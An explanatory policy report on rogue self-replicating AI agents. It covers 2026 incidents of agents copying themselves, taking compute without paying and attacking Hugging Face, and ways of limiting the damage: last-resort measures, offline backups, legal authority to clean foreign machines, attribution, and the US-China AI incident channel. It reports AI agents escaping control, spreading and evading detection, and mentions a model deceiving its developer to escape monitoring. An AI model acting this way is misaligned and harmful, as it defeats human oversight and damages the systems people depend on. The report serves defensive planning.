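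Rogue agents that are hard to eliminate may still be unable to do great damage, since that would take more skill or resources than staying hidden. The Mozi botnet, for example, has survived for years on thousands of devices, but most people have never noticed it.

The evidence from 2026 strengthens the early part of METR's argument. Agents have copied themselves between machines without help, and the Toronto worm obtained computing power without paying for it. OpenAI also took more than a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that organizations can overlook agents even on their own computers.

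The later part of the argument is almost untested, since no published case involves an agent that paid for its own computing for months while investigators were looking for it. OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers, and the replication tests had no defenders. METR's critics can no longer say that agents are unable to copy themselves, but they can still reasonably doubt that agents could stay hidden from a determined search.

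### Last-resort measures

Vermeer's study also examines what the United States could do quickly and alone about a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened human survival or the continuity of the American government. Such an AI would be far more dangerous than any agent in the laboratory tests. It might be able to keep running without people to maintain its hardware.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would protect many of the computers inside. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need for recovery, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate.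 Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would also be extremely hard. Vermeer examines three ways to do it.

| Target | What the government would need | Why the AI might keep communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them foreign | It could set up routes through smaller or private networks |
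| The domain name system | Control of the 12 organizations that run its central servers, nine of them American | Stored copies of the directory would work for about a day, and software can use numerical addresses without it |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people working at hundreds of sites around the world | Satellites and private connections would still carry some traffic |

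For the last option, Vermeer estimates that disabling just the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. But all three options would only slow or contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organize that work without the internet.

Vermeer expects a shutdown to cause massive economic harm, but gives no figure. The world economy produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day. If a shutdown stopped a tenth of that, three or four days would cost about $100 billion, as much as a worst-case version of the 2017 worms. A shutdown would also interrupt payments, emergency services and some industrial control systems, so it would make little sense against an agent that caused only financial losses.

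The study leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to a data center. These suit the agents in the 2026 tests much better, since defenders could isolate captured GPU machines without disconnecting everyone else. Vermeer argues that governments and companies should agree on such responses before a crisis, because nobody could organize them from scratch in a few hours. The study also concludes that the lack of good last-resort options makes prevention more important.

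### Limiting the harm when removal fails

An organization can recover even while the agent survives elsewhere, provided it has clean data and can keep the agent off its rebuilt machines. The agent may be able to wipe backups that share a network or passwords with the infected machines, so at least one backup should be offline. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that restored files can bring an infection back. The organization should therefore also keep several older backups in case the latest one contains the agent.

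Offline backups take effort because somebody usually has to connect and disconnect them. An organization that makes one each week could lose up to a week's work. It might accept that for old documents, but not for bank balances or patients' prescriptions, which need more frequent copies.

Staff also need a way to work while technicians rebuild the computers. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Its chairman said the volume of goods it handled fell by only about 20% in that time because employees did much of the work by hand. Manual work is harder to improvise in a hospital or control room, where staff need paper forms, printed contact lists and equipment they can operate without the network.

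A trial recovery shows whether these plans work. It may reveal that a backup is incomplete, that the only copy of its password is on an infected server, or that one system can't start until another is running. It also shows how long recovery takes. If technicians need five days to rebuild a hospital's prescription system but the staff can manage on paper for only two, the hospital needs a faster recovery or a better paper system.

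## What can governments do when the infected machines are in other countries?

A government can have infected machines in its own country cleaned or disconnected, but it usually has to ask others to do this abroad. Owners and hosting companies can act within hours if someone reaches and persuades them. Formal legal requests often take months, and the main cybercrime treaties cover investigating crimes, not removing software in an emergency. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have published few details.

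### A case in five countries

Suppose card payments start failing across Britain. Engineers at a payment company find that an AI agent is wiping the company's servers. They trace its connections to a rented GPU server in the United States, a university's computers in Germany, several thousand household devices in India and a company's data center in China. Nobody knows who released the agent, or whether anyone did.

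Britain can act immediately on its own networks. The payment company can isolate the damaged servers, and internet providers can block traffic from the addresses the engineers have found. These steps might restore payments, but the copies abroad could attack again from new addresses.

The table shows who could deal with those copies. The times are rough guesses that assume the people involved want to help.

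| Where the copies are | Who could act fastest | On what authority | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server, United States | The hosting company | Its contract with the customer | Hours |
| University computers, Germany | The university | It owns the machines | Hours |
| Household devices, India | Internet providers, then thousands of owners | Customer contracts, Indian law and ownership | Days for some, years for others |
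| Company data center, China | The company, or the Chinese authorities | Ownership, or Chinese law | Hours if they choose to, otherwise never |

The fastest route in each case is to ask for help directly instead of going through the courts. National computer emergency teams already exchange warnings informally, and in 2024 the United Nations opened a directory of official contacts for serious cyber incidents, which more than 100 countries have joined. A British official could therefore reach someone in each of the four governments on Monday, but these channels don't oblige anyone to disconnect a machine.

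The British also have to decide whether to ask for the machine to be disconnected, cleaned or seized. Disconnecting it from the network stops it from attacking and leaves the evidence in place, whereas shutting it down could erase anything held only in its memory. Cleaning it lets the owner use it again but may destroy the best clues to where the agent came from. Seizing it lets police study it properly, but a university might lose months of unrelated research. In most cases it would make sense to disconnect the machine first, then copy the evidence and clean the machine afterward.

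If the copies in the United States and Germany are gone by Monday night but those in China are still running on Friday, the agent has had four days to replace the copies it lost. Britain's safety therefore depends heavily on how quickly the slowest country responds.

### Why Britain can't simply clean the machines itself

A state has sovereignty, or authority, over its own territory, so police may not normally use their powers in another country without its permission. An international court stated this rule in 1927, and most lawyers apply it to computers too. If British police remotely wiped a server in Frankfurt, they would be enforcing the law in Germany. British intelligence agencies can obtain warrants under British law to interfere with equipment overseas, but these give them no rights under German or Chinese law.

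Governments disagree about whether cleaning an infected machine in another country without that country's permission always breaks international law. France considers any unauthorized intrusion into French systems by another state a violation of its sovereignty. Britain has argued since 2018 that international law has no such rule for cyber operations, and that they are unlawful only if they cross a higher threshold, such as coercing another state in its own affairs. Britain's position would therefore give governments more freedom to clean foreign machines than France's would.

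International law also has an emergency exception, the plea of necessity. It allows a state to break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, provided it does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. The plea suits a runaway agent unusually well because, unlike countermeasures, the more usual legal response, it does not require the victim to prove that a foreign government was responsible.

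But the conditions are strict. Britain would have to show that asking China had failed or would take too long, and that it could not protect itself by blocking the traffic. It could not rely on the plea if it had helped cause the emergency, for instance because the agent came from a British agency. If the Chinese data center also hosted a hospital's records, a clumsy attempt to remove the agent could injure people who had nothing to do with the attack.

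### The disputed duty to stop the harm

A state that can't enter another state's territory might still expect that state to deal with dangers there. In 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court cited every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

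The parallel with an agent of unknown origin is close, but governments disagree about whether this duty, often called due diligence, binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and Japan say it does. The United States and Britain say states have not yet established such a rule, so the victim in this case has rejected the legal argument that would help it most.

All UN members have endorsed a weaker, voluntary version. Under a norm from 2015, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Under another, they should respond to requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack. Government experts explained in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps once it knows about a problem, but does not have to monitor everything on its networks.

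Britain should therefore send each government a list of infected addresses and attack times as early as possible, so that none can plausibly claim ignorance afterward. What Britain could reasonably expect each government to do would still differ, because Germany would only have to call one university, while India would have to find thousands of households, many with devices that nobody knows how to update.

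### The removal of PlugX

PlugX is malware that gives hackers remote control of Windows computers. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a group known as Mustang Panda to develop a version of it, which also spread through USB drives. The infected computers kept contacting a server for instructions long after its operators had abandoned it. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia obtained the server's address for $7. Sekoia then received connections from about 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses every day, and from more than 170 countries over six months.

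This version of PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could have sent the command to every infected computer that contacted its server, but it was wary of the legal problems and left the decision to each country's authorities. French police began removing the malware in July 2024. In August, the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. By the time the last warrant expired on January 3, 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States.

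A 2016 change to American court rules made these warrants possible by allowing one judge to approve remote access to hacked computers in many districts. The owners did not have to consent, and many presumably did not know their computers were infected. The FBI first tested the command to make sure that it did nothing else, and it notified owners afterward through their internet providers.

The FBI's authority had limits that matter for a spreading agent. The FBI could only delete PlugX, and only from computers in the United States, which were a small fraction of those infected. It could not fix other problems on those computers, and an infected USB drive could bring the malware back. In other countries, removal depended on local law. Sekoia reported that 22 countries were interested in its removal service, but only 10 completed the legal arrangements. The American operation ended sixteen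 months after Sekoia's purchase. That pace was acceptable for abandoned malware but would be far too slow against an agent that doubled in number every three days.

Police have sometimes cleaned foreign computers without asking each government. In 2019 French police took over a server in France and used it to remove a worm called Retadup from about 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. In 2023 the FBI sent an uninstaller to computers infected with the Qakbot malware in the United States and abroad. Neither operation caused a notable diplomatic dispute. One can argue that the police only replied to infected computers that had contacted their server.

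That argument would not cover an agent like the Toronto worm, which did not receive commands from a server. To remove it remotely, police would have to break into each machine, which is much harder to describe as answering a call. Breaking in could also fail in ways that a tested self-delete command would not.

### Two cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, is the main agreement on cybercrime now in force. About 80 countries have joined, including Britain, Germany and the United States, but not India or China. Its members must make hacking a crime, give their own police powers to search and seize data, and help with each other's investigations. Each has a contact point available 24 hours a day.

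In the British case, the contact points could get American and German data preserved quickly, before the hosting company or the university deleted it. Obtaining the data takes longer. A 2014 review by the convention's committee found that formal requests typically took six months to two years. The convention also lets police read data stored abroad without asking the other government, but only if the data is public or someone with the legal right to disclose it agrees. It does not let them delete software from a foreign machine.

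The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually connect countries that have stayed out of the Budapest system. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It provides for similar requests and another network of contacts, but it is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. As of December 4, 2026, 96 countries had signed it, including Britain but not the United States, and only three had ratified it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Russia proposed the treaty, but Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reported that the government planned to submit it to parliament only by the end of 2026, and with reservations.

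Governments have not agreed on the rules for the meetings that will oversee the UN Cybercrime Convention. In January they failed to settle how far outside groups may take part (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Several governments already want to add to the convention, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol. China has proposed making it a crime to deliberately spread false information using AI. It also wants companies that supply technical support or payment services to be liable if they should have known that criminals were using them. Russia's longer list of proposals covers the criminal use of AI, extremism and offenses involving historical content, among other things.

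The European Union, Britain and Norway have urged restraint. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention isn't tied to any particular technology, so it can already apply to a crime committed with AI. This is true when a gang releases a hacking agent on purpose. Applying either treaty is harder when nobody meant to release the agent, because both define hacking as an intentional act. If no person intended the break-in, there may be no hacking offense to investigate, though other laws might punish whoever carelessly let the agent out.

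This gap should matter less on the first day than later, because police can open an investigation on suspicion, and an attack on a payment company is suspicious enough. But a government that did not want to help could use the doubt as an excuse. Both treaties also let governments refuse requests they think would harm their sovereignty or security.

### Attribution when nobody is in charge

Attribution means establishing who built, released or controls an attack. Investigators usually combine many weak clues, such as who paid for the servers, whether the code resembles earlier attacks, what hours the hackers work and who would benefit from the damage. This takes time. The American government formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry seven months after the attack, and Russia for NotPetya nearly eight months after.

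An AI agent weakens several of these clues. It works at all hours. It writes many of its commands as it goes, so their style reflects the model more than the person who released it. It may have chosen its victims only because it could break into their machines. If it has been running without an operator for weeks, there may be no messages to intercept and no payments to follow.

The AI model used in an attack could be the most misleading clue about who was responsible. Qwen, for example, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, but anyone in the world can download it. British investigators who found Qwen on the attacking machines would therefore learn almost nothing about who was behind the attack. A newspaper headline about "Chinese AI" attacking British banks would be accurate about the model's origin, but it would seriously mislead readers by implying that China was responsible.

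Some evidence of where the agents came from might survive. The harness and the original instructions could identify their author, and the earliest infected machine could lead to whoever rented or owned it. Agents also keep records of their work, which human hackers try not to do. But in the Hugging Face breach, the agents' messages to each other were on OpenAI's systems, where the victim could not see them. A company or government may therefore hold the best evidence without yet knowing that it has lost control of its agent.

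Finding the source would not settle whether a state is legally responsible. A state is responsible for its own agencies, even when they exceed their orders, and for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its control. If an army lost control of an AI agent it had built, other governments would probably hold its state responsible. A state's responsibility is less clear if a private laboratory lost control of an agent that the government knew nothing about. The government might then be responsible only for failing to act once it knew, which is part of the dispute over due diligence.

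### How an accident could look like an attack

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq because of the timing and because some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates. Before anyone retaliated, investigators found that the intruders were two teenagers in California and a slightly older one in Israel.

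A runaway agent could produce the same kind of coincidence. Because the Viasat attack came just before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a military that suddenly loses satellite communications has good reason to fear an invasion. If an agent accidentally caused such a failure during a dispute over Taiwan, commanders would have to decide whether it signaled an attack long before investigators could find the cause. They might disable the other side's networks as a precaution. The other side, knowing it had not caused the failure, would see this as an unprovoked attack.

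No publicly known cyberattack has started a war, and governments have usually answered even very destructive ones with sanctions, indictments or expulsions. Identifying the attacker takes months, which has probably helped by giving leaders time to calm down. But those attacks ended, or at least slowed, during the investigation. Leaders would find it harder to wait if an agent kept returning to the payment system every few days.

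It could help if governments had a trusted way to ask each other whether an agent is theirs, although the answer might be false. A government that has lost control of an agent might deny owning it out of embarrassment, and one that launched an attack deliberately might claim it was an accident. A denial is more convincing if the government also shuts down the copies on its territory and shares what it finds.

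### The US-China incident channel

The breaches of summer 2026 put this problem on the agenda of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. In early September, Nikkei Asia reported that the United States wanted to discuss curbing AI-directed cyberattacks when President Xi Jinping visited the White House. Reuters described an American proposal for AI laboratories in both countries to share information that would help stop such attacks before they spread. Stan (2026) notes in *What the US-China AI talks are really about* that both reports relied on anonymous sources. China reportedly wanted to use the visit to reopen discussion of American limits on chip exports.

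On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. They kept chip controls out of the proposal, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

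*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on September 25 that the meetings between the US and Chinese leaders had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day, both governments confirmed in published statements that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

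The American fact sheet refers to "SI incidents" ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) but does not define them (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). So it is unclear whether a self-replicating agent of unknown origin would count, particularly if it had not yet hurt anyone. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the US-China incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

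The arrangement also has no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that it should be judged as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other better, which lowers the risk of accidental escalation. By this standard, even a simple telephone line could be worthwhile if someone answers the calls.

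Public statements in November were warm but gave little detail. On November 10, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

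Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account does not mention the channel. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

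The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The pledge should make escalation through an automatic counterattack less likely, but it would do nothing about an agent that is no longer under any military's control.

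In the five-country case, Britain could not use the channel directly. It could ask the United States to pass on a warning about the Chinese data center, but American officials would then have to vouch for British evidence and might want to check it first. The other four governments would each be dealing with the same agent through different contacts.

### The Manchester Compact and reporting laws

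Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which it wants to negotiate while it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI, and countries would commit to disclosing risks and incidents. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

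All five countries in the example belong to the G20, so the group suits the problem better than a bilateral channel. But the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the September summit that the country rejects any "globalist scheme of control". Britain might therefore do better to seek a narrow promise to exchange warnings, which the United States has already agreed to with China, than common rules for AI companies. The compact is still only a proposal, and it would not give anyone the power to clean infected machines.

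Governments can share warnings only about incidents they know about, and some have begun to require companies to report them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give them 72 hours. The Paypers' November article *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.

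The reporting deadlines are long compared with how quickly an agent could spread. If an agent doubled every three days, there would be twice as many copies after 72 hours and 32 times as many after 15 days. At the pace of Palisade's chain, the agent would run out of suitable machines long before even New York's 72-hour deadline. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for advanced models asks for a first report sooner, within two days, if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

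California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control over a model if this causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as well. An agent that quietly spread through a thousand servers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer in this way might not have to be reported.

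These laws apply to developers, who may be the last to learn that someone has built an agent on their open-weight model. If someone put Alibaba's Qwen into a worm, for example, Alibaba would not know, and the person responsible would be unlikely to report it. The laws should work best for accidents like the one in July, where the evidence is in the company's own systems. California and New York would then have to pass the warning to the federal government, which would have to pass it to everyone else.

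### Would rival governments cooperate?

There is a good case that rival governments would cooperate against a self-replicating agent. Their companies use much of the same software and equipment, so an agent loose in one country is likely to reach the others. NotPetya, malware that Western governments attribute to Russia, also hit Russian companies. Governments should also find it easier to discuss an agent that belongs to nobody than a spy operation, because none of them has to admit responsibility. China and the United States have each said publicly that AI must stay under human control, and an outbreak would test that position.

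Precedents for cooperation include the worldwide effort to block Conficker's web addresses. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated even during an arms race. They set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent collisions between their warships. Sekoia's removal of PlugX shows that cooperation can also respect sovereignty, since each government decided what happened on its own territory.

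The first objection is that hotlines can fail in the kind of crisis they were built for. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a line meant for cyber incidents to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message, but it did not settle the dispute. Governments can also show anger by refusing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

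Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. A detailed warning can reveal which networks a government can watch, and the rival may suspect a trick. Intelligence agencies also have reasons not to want foreigners examining compromised machines. If the AI agent had landed on a computer that one of these agencies was already using, cleaning it properly could expose the agency's operation. The United States accuses Chinese hackers of hiding in American power and water systems to prepare for a conflict, and China has accused the NSA of breaking into the center that keeps its national time.

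Rivalry over AI could also discourage the United States from sharing information with China. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal were already straining relations when the Shenzhen summit ended. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a spying scandal around the head of the chipmaker Nvidia in the same weeks. With relations this strained, an American official who sent China a full technical account of a leading model's failure would risk being accused of giving away secrets.

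Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of information. A list of infected addresses, with the times of the attacks, reveals little and lets the government receiving it start disconnecting machines within the hour. Governments could agree on the list's format in advance and practice sending it. They will be far less willing to share the agent's weights, explain how it escaped or let foreign investigators see the first infected machine. A government whose own agency had built the agent would have the most to hide and would also know best how to stop it.
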